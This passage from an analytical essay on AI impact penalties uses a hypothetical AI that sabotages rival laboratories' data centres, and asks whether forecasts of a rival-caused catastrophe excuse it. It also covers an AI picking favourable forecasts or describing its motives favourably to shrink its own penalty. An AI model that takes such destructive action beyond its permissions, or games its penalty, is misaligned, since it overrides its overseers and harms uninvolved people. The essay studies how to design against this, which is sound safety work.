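| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts, assuming rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The highest figure in the table, 12.3%, is about a quarter of the lower threshold. At that value of p, the penalty for the attack is about 48 if expectations are taken first and 53 if it is calculated outcome by outcome, while the gain is 10. The AI models give higher probabilities than the people do for 2050 and 2100. Their forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), so the choice of model alone can change p by a factor of five.

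The gap between the two human groups used to be wider. In the institute's 2022 tournament, which Hadshar helped to write up, AI experts put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and superforecasters at 2.13%. The figures for human extinction were 3% and 0.38%, respectively. The experts' median for catastrophe has since more than halved, but the 2026 panel contains different people, so this isn't good evidence that anyone changed their mind.

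Medians don't show the most extreme forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen for their disagreement, the worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a December 2024 survey in which the middle half of researchers gave between 1% and 25% for extinction or extreme disempowerment, and a few went as high as 100%. So some credible people put p above both thresholds, at least for the century as a whole, and an AI could justify the attack by choosing which expert to rely on.

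The comparison also depends on β. At β = 0.2, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and about 0.17, within the range of these forecasts. Whether the AI attacked would then depend on whose forecast it used, and a designer would do better to change the penalty than to try to determine which forecast is right.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects numbers like these altogether, arguing that nobody can derive the probability of extinction by AI from experience because no past class of events resembles it. This objection applies to a confident 0.1% as much as to a confident 90%. But the battery AI needs a high estimate to justify attacking, so its attack has no sound basis if no estimate does.

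### What evidence would be enough

The battery AI might have evidence that the forecasters lack. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how strong that evidence would have to be. The rule multiplies the odds of the catastrophe by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. A p of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, and the other threshold means odds of 5 to 1.

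| Starting forecast | Ratio needed to reach 0.5 | Ratio needed to reach 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (superforecasters, by 2030) | 999 | 4,995 |
| 0.3% (experts, by 2030) | 332 | 1,662 |
| 1% (experts, by 2030, rapid progress) | 99 | 495 |
| 20% (worried group, by 2100) | 4 | 20 |

The first three rows are high starting points for the battery AI's forecast, because they cover every developer in the world over several years, while the forecast covers only a few rivals next spring.

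False alarms limit how large the ratio can be. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of seeing the same alarming evidence when no catastrophe is coming, because it might misread a log or somebody might plant a forgery. The ratio then can't exceed 100, so if p starts at 0.3%, it can't rise above about 23%, however frightening the evidence looks. A second piece of evidence could raise p further, but only if the mistake or forgery that produced the first wouldn't also produce the second.

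Published forecasts tend to move much less than this. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median of 46 experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts were told to assume several new AI capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That is a factor of five, while the battery AI needs a factor of 332. A leaked record of a rival's system escaping its controls would presumably be stronger evidence than a test score.

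In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 24 forecasters, nearly all of them AI experts, what events would change their estimate of extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecasts. The most informative question asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. On average, it provided about 6% of the information that knowing whether extinction occurs would provide. The best of the popular questions taken from forecasting sites provided 0.28%. The exact figures mean little with so few raters, but an overseer can borrow the method and have the battery AI record, before it investigates, which findings would raise p and which would lower it, because an investigation can't test p if no finding would lower it.

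### When rivals respond to one another

Suppose the AI gives each of five rival laboratories a 15% chance of causing the catastrophe. If these risks are independent, p, the probability that at least one laboratory causes it, is 1 − 0.85^5, or about 0.56, and the attack is worthwhile if expectations are taken first. If one accident would frighten all five into stopping, or the same flaw affects them all, the risks rise and fall together. At the extreme, either all five fail or none does, and p is 0.15. The AI could therefore estimate each laboratory's risk correctly and still misjudge p by a factor of nearly four.

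Racing has the opposite effect. If each laboratory cuts corners because it expects the others to, each one's chance of causing a catastrophe might rise to 30%, and this fear can reinforce itself. If the risks are independent, p is then about 0.83, almost at the second threshold.

The battery AI should therefore calculate p under several assumptions about how the laboratories react, and an overseer should be suspicious if only one of them justifies the attack. The experts in the 2026 survey disagreed on this point. Some expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Companies also reacted after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.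 According to insider.gr, OpenAI's head told staff he was open to slowing down, and Anthropic's head published a call for the industry to do so. A forecaster would still have to judge how far the companies would act on these statements.

### Why p is hard to score

Forecasters normally earn trust by being right about things that people can check. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes the usual test, which is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, but points out that this works poorly for a prediction that everyone will die.

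Even if there would be survivors to check the forecasts, catastrophes are too rare to provide a good test. If the true risk were 1% a year, the world would still have about a 50% chance of going 70 years without a catastrophe, so such a period would be only weak evidence against a 1% forecast.

The forecast in an inaction baseline is even harder to test. If the AI attacks, no one can observe what would have happened had it waited. If it waits, the forecast can be checked, but the AI waits only when it gives catastrophe a low probability. Its record of checked forecasts would therefore contain only low ones, and an overseer could never learn from that record whether to trust a forecast of 0.9 from this AI.

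The baseline forecast also needs to be causal, meaning that it estimates what would happen if something kept the battery AI idle regardless of what it had seen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, distinguishes causal forecasts from conditional ones. A conditional forecast would estimate how often catastrophe follows when the AI does nothing. That estimate would be misleadingly low, because the AI does nothing mainly when the rivals look harmless.

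The institute's researchers can score causal forecasts in a strategy game, Freeciv, by loading a saved game, changing one thing, playing on many times and counting the outcomes. To test the battery AI's predictor, a designer could have it forecast how often a rival player starts a war if the predictor's own side stays idle, then run the game a hundred times. A bad score would be a strong reason not to rely on the predictor, but a good score would be only weak evidence that it can forecast what rival laboratories will do, because rival players in a game are much simpler.

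### What can be scored

The battery AI's beliefs about its rivals should imply many smaller predictions that resolve within months, such as when a laboratory will release its next model, how much it will spend on data centres and how many security incidents it will report. Forecasters already work on such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes near-term forecasts of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR. On its dashboard, the four AI models predicted the top score on a general index of AI capability six months ahead. The dashboard also covers AI incidents far smaller than a global catastrophe. Harford considers these smaller losses useful because people can observe them.

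Suppose the battery AI makes 20 separate predictions that a rival will skip a planned safety test, each with 80% confidence, and only nine come true. A well-calibrated forecaster would get nine or fewer right less than once in a thousand times. The overseer would have good reason to think the AI exaggerates its rivals' recklessness, and to distrust its p as well.

A good forecasting record proves less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 of 172 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved. It found almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-run risk.

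The same results also give reason not to rely on the superforecasters' low numbers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. A forecaster who underestimates how quickly rivals' systems improve may also underestimate p.

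### How accurate AI forecasters are

On questions that do resolve, AI systems are quickly catching up with skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, and adjusts it for the difficulty of the questions. Lower is better. Before adjustment, a forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.04, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017, about a year of progress, and projected parity for November 2026. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February that people were still ahead, and expected AI to pass its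 professional forecasters by mid-2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark by July 2026. AI systems had matched superforecasters by May on its dataset questions, which are about how series such as share prices or conflict counts will move. Its market questions come from prediction platforms and more often need judgment about one-off events. On these, the best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecaster median. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. One of the tournament's questions was whether an American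 state or a European Union country would restrict the building of data centres.

The comparison on ForecastBench has weaknesses. The superforecasters last answered its questions in 2024, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare their forecasts with AI forecasts of different questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that developers enter many systems every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also describes the results as closer to parity than to a clear lead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares the tournament wins to exhibition results.

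For the battery case, the bigger doubt is whether this skill extends to the kind of forecast p requires. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. People at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters. Nobody has shown that AI systems are good at causal or very long-range forecasts. Even if an AI's skill earned it a place at the top of the Metaculus Cup, its estimate of what rivals would do in its absence could be worthless.

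### Past fears of a rival

Historians can sometimes check a fear about a rival against the rival's own records, which an overseer can't do. A few well-known cases aren't enough to estimate how often such fears are wrong, but they show how the mistakes happen.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier, and in 1942 leading American scientists still thought Germany might be ahead. *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (Walker 1989) describes how the German army concluded early in 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

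The United States meanwhile spent about $2 billion on its own bomb, and the Allies sabotaged Germany's supply of heavy water, which German reactor experiments needed. In February 1944, two years after the German army had lost interest in a bomb, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water and killed 14 Norwegian civilians. That November, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how little Germany had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project soon afterwards, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bombs on Japan.

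In a now declassified estimate from August 1958, American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Many politicians treated this estimate of Soviet industrial capacity as a prediction, and warned of a "missile gap" between the Soviet Union and the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting about his missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and sped up American missile programmes after taking office. By September 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to lower the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Only about four missiles were in service. An AI that reads its rivals' announcements could make the same mistake, because laboratories also have reasons to exaggerate what they are about to do.

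Fear of Soviet biological weapons turned out to be justified, so an overseer who had learned from the first two cases to discount every alarm would have been wrong about this one. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak from a secret weapons plant, which would have violated a 1972 treaty that the Soviet Union had signed. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes an enormous effort that had expanded after the treaty banned it. Western governments learned its scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. They responded by pressing Soviet and then Russian leaders in private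 and negotiating visits to the laboratories, though they never got into the main military ones.

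## Baselines and rules that stop rivals' predicted acts from excusing harm

A forecast can pass every test and still put p at 0.95. With the inaction baseline and a loss-only measure, the penalty for the battery AI's attack is then 0 if the AI takes expectations before measuring losses, and 3 if it measures losses outcome by outcome. The AI gains 10 from the attack, so at β = 1 it attacks in either case. A gentle rescue, which leaves the world at 100, gets no penalty. A designer who wants to allow the rescue and stop the attack can change the baseline, use several forecasts at once, limit the AI's actions directly, or base the penalty on a causal definition of harm.

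Unless stated otherwise, the illustrative penalties below use a loss-only measure, β = 1 and p = 0.95. The AI compares its options, so a large penalty for attacking won't stop the attack if the penalty for waiting is even larger.

### The starting state

The designer could measure change from the world as it was when the AI began. This baseline doesn't depend on a forecast, so it stays at 100. The attack gets a penalty of 60 and the gentle rescue gets 0.

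But doing nothing now gets a penalty as well. If the AI stays idle, the world falls to 5 on average, and the penalty is 95. The attack scores 10 − 60 = −50 and doing nothing scores −95, so an AI with only these two options attacks. For any β and p, it attacks when

10 − 60β > −100pβ, which means p > 0.6 − 0.1/β

This is the same threshold as for the inaction baseline that takes expectations first. The starting-state baseline increases the penalty for the attack but does not make the AI less likely to choose it.

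The same arithmetic gives the AI a reason to interfere with other people's changes, as in the sushi example. A designer could prevent this by subtracting the penalty for doing nothing from the penalty for every action, so that other people's changes cancel out. The attack's penalty would then be 60 − 95, which becomes 0 under a loss-only measure, so the designer would in effect be using the inaction baseline again.

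### Looking one step ahead

The stepwise inaction baseline leaves out only the AI's latest action. Without rollouts, it gives the attack a penalty of 60 if the catastrophe is more than one step away. The gentle rescue and doing nothing both get 0, and p has no effect.

This misses delayed damage, as it does with the vase dropped from a tall building. The AI could plant malware in the rivals' data centres with a timer set for next week and never be penalised for it.

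Rollouts detect the malware, but they also make the penalty depend on the forecast again, because the rollout without the attack continues until the rivals cause the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is imminent, the penalty for the attack is again 0 or 3. Shorter rollouts only postpone the problem. If the designer cuts them off after 30 steps and weights each step equally, then with expectations taken first, the AI leaves the rivals alone while the catastrophe is 50 steps away but attacks once it is 14 steps away.

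Lindner and colleagues suggest a different change, in which the rollout after an action follows the AI's current policy instead of inaction. This would let an AI plan the landing as well as the jump. But if a designer also used the current policy in the baseline rollout, the AI's own planned acts would excuse harm, just as rivals' predicted acts can. If the AI's policy is to attack, then in the rollout where it skips the attack today, it attacks tomorrow, so attacking today changes almost nothing relative to the baseline.

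### Assuming that the rivals behave harmlessly

The designer can also keep the rollouts but have the AI assume that no other actor does serious harm. The assumption has to apply both to the prediction with the AI's action and to the prediction without it. If it applied only to the baseline, the AI would compare a dangerous world with a harmless one and again incur a penalty of 95 for doing nothing. When both predictions assume harmless rivals, doing nothing and the gentle rescue each leave 100 against a baseline of 100. The attack leaves 40 against 100, so its penalty is 60 at every p.

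"Harmless" is hard to define. A definition that excludes only deliberate harm does not cover a laboratory that causes a catastrophe by accident. If it also excludes accidents, the designer must decide which ones, and whether an asteroid impact counts as one. Assuming that other people do nothing would be simpler, but then an AI that dug a hole in a pavement would not be penalized when a pedestrian fell into it.

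The pavement example shows a more general fault. An AI that assumes others are harmless receives no penalty for helping them do harm. Suppose the battery AI could earn 10 by selling the rivals a component that raises p from 0.3 to 0.6. The ordinary inaction baseline penalizes the sale by 30, because the average value of the world falls from 70 to 40. If the AI assumes that the rivals will use the component harmlessly, the penalty is 0.

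A designer could calculate both penalties and apply the larger one. The attack would then get a penalty of 60, the sale 30, and both the gentle rescue and inaction 0. Dumping battery waste shortly before a predicted disaster would again get the full penalty of 20, because one of the two calculations leaves the disaster out. This rule stops rivals' predicted acts from excusing harm but still penalizes the AI for provoking or equipping them. The designer would still have to define harmless behavior, and the rule would block the attack even when the forecast is right and nothing gentler would work.

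### A safe default in place of inaction

Lindner and colleagues argue that the baseline should be a safe policy, and that doing nothing isn't always safe. For example, a car can't safely stop on a highway the way a cleaning robot can stop where it is. They suggest that experts could design a default policy known to be safe, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider how to choose a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control an open problem, which designers must solve before using impact penalties in those tasks.

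In the battery case, the default might be to keep designing batteries and send regulators proof of any serious danger. The warning leaves the world at 95, so the attack gets a penalty of 55 and the gentle rescue gets 0. Doing nothing gets a penalty of about 90 because it falls far short of the default. The AI would have a strong reason to send the warning, which matches the default and so gets no penalty.

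This works only if the default would avert the catastrophe. Suppose the regulators would act on the warning only half the time, and the catastrophe has probability 0.95 if they don't. The default is then worth about 50 on average, and the penalty for the attack falls to just under 10 with expectations first and to about 29 outcome by outcome. If the regulators would never act, the penalty falls to 0 with expectations first and to about 3 outcome by outcome.

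### Deferring to a human

Another possible default is to ask a person and do whatever they decide. The AI would then compare each action with what would have happened if it had asked. If the person would have chosen the gentle rescue, the baseline is 100, so the attack gets a penalty of 60 and the rescue gets none. If the person would have told the AI to wait, the baseline averages 5, so the attack's penalty is again 0 or 3 and the rescue still gets none. The AI therefore has to predict the person's decision as well as the rivals' actions, and if it expects the person to hesitate, it can use that as part of its excuse for the attack.

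An AI sometimes has no time to defer to a human. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes an autonomous car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, but whose driver needs 10 seconds to take control. Handing over control leads to the same collision as doing nothing.

An AI that asks its designer before acting doesn't need to predict the answer. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could signal that the designer should give feedback, instead of just reducing the reward. But a catastrophic baseline would make the penalty too low to trigger the signal. If the AI asks only about actions with a penalty above 20, it would ask about the attack at p = 0.05 but go ahead without asking at p = 0.95. Calculating the signal as if rivals were harmless would fix this, because the attack would then have a penalty of 60 whatever the forecast. Nayebi's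 design avoids the problem by ranking deference above every other objective, so the AI doesn't need a large penalty before it defers.

### The highest penalty over a range of forecasts

The AI could calculate the penalty for every credible value of p and use the highest. If those values run from 0.05 to 0.95, the penalty for the attack is highest at 0.05. It is 55 there if the AI takes expectations before calculating the penalty, and 57 if it calculates the penalty outcome by outcome. Doing nothing and the gentle rescue have a penalty of 0 at every value of p.

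The AI then attacks only if the whole range is above the usual threshold of 0.5 or about 0.83. One model that predicts a high probability of catastrophe no longer leads it to attack if another credible model predicts a low one. The remedy also largely restores the penalty for waste. If the disaster is 10 steps away and γ is 0.99, the penalty for dumping is about 19 at p = 0.05, compared with about 3 at p = 0.95. The AI is still penalized for selling the component, because each model in the range predicts how the sale would change the rivals' behavior.

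The drawback is that the attack stays blocked even if 0.95 is correct. How serious this is depends on whether the attack would ever be right. Someone independent of the AI also needs to set the range. If the AI can discard the models that give low probabilities and narrow the range to between 0.6 and 0.95, the attack again gets no penalty when expectations are taken first. If the range extends down to 0, the attack gets the same penalty of 60 as when the AI assumes its rivals are harmless.

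Whether using the worst case is cautious depends on what the designer applies it to. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) mentions a standard rule for decisions under a set of probability distributions: choose the action with the best expected result under the least favorable distribution. If the designer applies this rule to people's prospects instead of the penalty, the AI chooses the attack, because the attack guarantees 40, while doing nothing yields only 5 if p is 0.95.

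### Fixed limits

A designer could avoid baselines altogether and instead give the AI a monthly budget, a cap on its computing power, and a rule against logging in to machines that the company doesn't own. The attack breaks the last rule whatever the value of p. Emailing the rivals a description of the flaw in their system breaks none of the rules, so this form of gentle rescue is still allowed.

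Such rules bring back the problem that led Armstrong and Levinstein to propose low impact, since the list of rules has to grow with the AI's abilities. The battery AI could stay within all three limits and still persuade a rival's employee to wreck the data centres. Krakovna and colleagues think constraints work well when designers know exactly what an AI must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general criterion. For example, an AI that must always be able to restore the starting state can never make an omelette, however large the reward.

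A fixed penalty for breaking such a rule is more flexible, but it ignores the size of the damage. Krakovna and colleagues examined a measure that gives the same maximum penalty for anything irreversible, whether the AI breaks one vase or a hundred. In one of their gridworlds, the AI had to push a box out of its way, and every push was irreversible. The penalty therefore gave it no reason to avoid the shortest route, which left the box stuck in a corner. In the battery case, a warning to regulators and the attack are both irreversible, so both would get the same penalty.

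Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, prove a broader limit on objectives that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, not on what would otherwise have happened. Under mild conditions, every such objective has some change in the environment after which the AI's best choice by that objective is needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would serve people at least as well and harm them less. In one of their examples, an assistant manages an investment and tries to limit how much the return varies. It would rather shrink or cancel the investment than make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, because it can't tell losses it causes from losses the market causes. The theorem covers objectives, not prohibitions, and it gives no estimate of how often such changes occur.

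### When somebody else would have done it anyway

The attack on the rivals is a case of what philosophers call preemption, in which one actor causes a harm that another would otherwise have caused soon afterwards. In Richens and colleagues' example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. On the most widely accepted account of harm, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so on this account Alice did him no harm, which seems wrong. An inaction baseline excuses the battery AI in the same way, with the rivals in Eve's place.

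Richens and colleagues turn the standard account of harm into a formula. They choose a default action, calculate for each possible future how much worse off people are than they would have been under the default, ignore any gains, and average the results. They illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%. With no treatment as the default, the first treatment's harm is zero, but the second's is 10% because it kills some patients who would have recovered untreated.

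If the default in the battery case is to do nothing, this formula is the same as the loss-only penalty calculated outcome by outcome. The attack therefore gets a penalty of 3, so the basic definition doesn't remove the excuse.

To handle preemption, Richens and colleagues measure harm along chosen causal routes. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, because she takes his clubs, and indirectly, because Eve no longer robs him. To find the direct harm, they remove Alice's theft but assume Eve still does nothing, as she actually did. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice harmed him. Applied to the battery AI, the method removes the attack but assumes the rivals still do nothing, as they do after the attack. The world would be at 100 instead of 40, so the direct harm is 60 at every p. The gentle rescue causes no direct harm, and neither does inaction, since that is the default.

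The designer still has to decide when to leave out the indirect route. Richens and colleagues compare two stories with the same causal structure. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. They use the direct measure and judge that Alice harmed Bob. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Here they use the overall measure and judge that Alice did not harm Bob, because she shot him precisely to prevent the torture.

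The battery AI resembles Alice in both stories. It attacks to stop the rivals, which suggests the overall measure and a penalty of 3. But it does so to save its own project, so it also acts for its own gain, like the thief. That suggests the direct measure and a penalty of 60. If the choice depends on motive, an AI that describes its motives favorably could lower its own penalty. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the routes gives the modeller too much freedom to produce a preferred result. Richens and colleagues reply that direct and overall harm answer different questions, and that researchers who measure the effects of medical treatments also have to specify whether they want the direct or overall effect.

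The choice of harm measure makes a large difference. Richens and colleagues propose that an AI should maximize people's expected utility minus λ times the expected harm, where λ expresses how strongly it avoids causing harm. People's expected utility is 40 if the AI attacks and 5 if it does nothing. The AI would therefore prefer the attack under the overall measure unless λ was above about 12, but under the direct measure it would reject the attack at any λ above about 0.6.

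### Harm measured against a default level

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers and colleagues give an example close to a catastrophic baseline. A military drone has to decide whether to bomb one of two camps. One holds refugees and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees, but the drone can't tell which is which. Considering only the refugees' expected utility, it bombs a camp and hits the refugees. They are no worse off than if the drone had done nothing, but Beckers and colleagues hold that it harmed them.

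Their definition has two main conditions. The outcome must be worse for the victim than a default level of utility, and the action must have caused this outcome instead of a better one. To test for causation, they imagine a different action while keeping some facts as they actually were. In the drone case, they can keep it fixed that the rebels did not kill the refugees. The refugees would then be alive without the bomb, so the bomb harmed them.

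Beckers and colleagues measure harm by taking the default level or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower, and subtracting the actual utility. They use the largest result over all the alternatives. In the battery case, if the default is 100 and we hold fixed that the rivals caused no catastrophe, the attack causes a harm of 60 at every p. The gentle rescue causes no harm, since it leaves people at the default.

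Whether the attack counts as harm then depends on the default level. Beckers and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it shows where people disagree. For example, they would say that a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. In the AI's case, someone who thinks people are entitled to an ordinary world will set the default at 100, while someone who uses the outcome the AI predicts will set it at 5, and the attack will again count as harmless.

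Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. In another version of the autonomous car case, the car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, who would have suffered worse injuries in the collision. If the car's only options were the fence and the collision, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer could argue that the harm was justified. If the car could also have alerted Bob, who would then have avoided both, it strictly harmed him.

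Unlike most of the other remedies, this one takes the AI's gentler options into account. If the battery AI can only attack or do nothing, the attack causes strict harm only in futures where no catastrophe was coming, and the expected strict harm is 3. If the AI could also have sent regulators a warning that leaves the world at 95, the attack causes a strict harm of at least 55 in every future. An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* describes strict harm as almost the same as the paper's own measure, except that strict harm uses the largest harm over all possible default actions and applies a cut-off at the default utility.

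### Whether the AI pays for what the rivals do

If the AI attacks, its penalty under either definition covers at most the 60 it destroys itself, and none of the 100 that the rivals would have destroyed. The definitions differ in how they treat an AI that lets the catastrophe happen.

With inaction as the default, Richens and colleagues' measure assigns zero harm to standing by, even if a single email would have stopped the rivals. Beckers and colleagues criticize this in the medical example, because a doctor who treated nobody would count as harming nobody. Under their own definition, failing to act can be a cause. If a gentle rescue was available and the default is 100, an AI that stands by harms people by 100 whenever the catastrophe happens, or 95 on average at p = 0.95. A penalty based on this definition would therefore punish the AI for harm that the rivals did.

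That could push an AI into the attack. Suppose its only options are to attack or do nothing. In a simple causal model, the better outcome it could have brought about was worth 40, so standing by has an expected harm of 38. The attack scores 10 − 60 = −50, and the AI waits. But suppose the model represents the attack's side damage, such as the loss of hospital computing, as a separate fact. The definition then allows a comparison with an attack that nobody could have carried out, in which the side damage stays at its actual level of zero. That outcome is worth 100, so standing by has an expected harm of 95, and the AI attacks.

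Richens and colleagues make this objection with a story about a drowning soldier. An officer could try to rescue him, but one sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so under Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues think the officer only failed to help, and couldn't have saved the soldier anyway. Marklund and colleagues make the related point that an AI shouldn't be measured against the best attainable result, because it can fall short of that and still do good.

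The direct measure with inaction as the default seems the better choice for limiting an AI's impact. It penalizes the AI for the damage it causes and gives it no reason to attack just to avoid a penalty for standing by. But like the assumption of harmless rivals, it hides the harm done by selling rivals a component, because it holds their behavior fixed. A designer would again need to calculate the ordinary penalty too and apply the larger of the two.

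### What the calculation costs

Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm under their definition is computationally hard. In the worst case, the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of variables, partly because a program may have to try many combinations of facts to hold fixed. Ten variables give 1,024 combinations, and 40 give about a trillion.

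They expect most practical models to be small enough to check completely. They also point out that the calculation is quick if it holds nothing fixed and computes only what would have happened without the action, but that test fails in cases of preemption. Richens and colleagues doubt that realistic models will be small. Even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, so a program couldn't list them all.

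The battery case needs much less searching because the designer already knows which fact matters. Holding only the rivals' behavior fixed takes two predictions, as an ordinary rollout comparison does. The greater difficulty is getting the causal model behind those predictions. Richens and colleagues mostly assume that the model is known, and they stress that outcome data alone can't identify what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. When the model is unknown, they can calculate only an upper bound on the harm. A designer would have even less data about the rivals, because there are no trials in which an AI attacked some laboratories and left others alone.

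### The remedies compared

The table gives penalties at p = 0.95. Where the attack has two figures under one condition, the lower is calculated with expectations first and the higher outcome by outcome. The direct-harm row assumes inaction is the default action, and the last row assumes a default level of 100.

| Remedy | Attack | Doing nothing | Does p still matter? | Gentle rescue allowed? | Who must supply what |
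|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 60 | 95 | Yes, through the penalty for doing nothing | Yes | Designer: a record of the starting state |
| Stepwise, one step | 60 | 0 | Only if the catastrophe is one step away | Yes | AI: a one-step prediction |
| Stepwise with rollouts, catastrophe imminent | 0 or 3 | 0 | Yes | Yes | AI: a forecast of the rivals |
| Harmless rivals | 60 | 0 | No | Yes | Designer: a definition of "harmless" |
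| Larger of the harmless-rivals and ordinary penalties | 60 | 0 | Not as an excuse for the attack | Yes | Designer: the same definition; AI: a forecast of the rivals |
| Safe default (a warning that works) | 55 | About 90 | Yes, through the penalty for doing nothing | Yes | Experts: a default that averts the catastrophe |
| Deferring, if the person would choose rescue | 60 | 95 | Yes, through the penalty for doing nothing | Yes | AI: a prediction of the person's answer |
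| Deferring, if the person would wait | 0 or 3 | 0 | Yes | Yes | AI: predictions of the person and the rivals |
| Highest penalty for p from 0.05 to 0.95 | 55 or 57 | 0 | Only if the whole range is high | Yes | Independent forecasters: the range |
| Fixed limits | Forbidden | Allowed | No | If it breaks no limit | Designer: a complete list of limits |
| Direct harm (Richens and colleagues) | 60 | 0 | No | Yes | Designer: a causal model, a default action and the routes to count |
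| Harm below a default level (Beckers and colleagues) | 60 | 38 to 95 | Yes, through the penalty for doing nothing | Yes | Designer: a causal model and a default level |

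## The case for and against acting on such a forecast

A penalty on direct harm blocks the attack at every value of p, even at 0.95, where attacking leaves people with 40 and waiting leaves them with 5 on average. If the rivals really are about to kill most people, an AI that avoids the penalty by waiting does nothing to protect them.

If the loss-only penalty takes expectations first, it reaches zero at p = 0.6, the same point where attacking starts to leave people better off on average than waiting. (The gain on the battery task lowers the AI's actual threshold to 0.5 at β = 1.) Above 0.6, the penalty agrees with an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, so anyone who calls the permission to attack a defect needs an objection to that comparison or to the numbers in it.

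One of those numbers is the attack's chance of success, which the example sets at 100%. Suppose instead that the attack works with probability s, and that if it fails, the rivals rebuild and the original danger returns. Its average result is then 40(1 − p(1 − s)). At p = 0.95, attacking beats waiting if s is above about 8%, but at p = 0.7, s must be above about 64%. The comparison also leaves out warning regulators, which is much better than attacking if they act on the warning, so the case for attacking depends on whether anything gentler would work.

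### Why weak acts might not be enough

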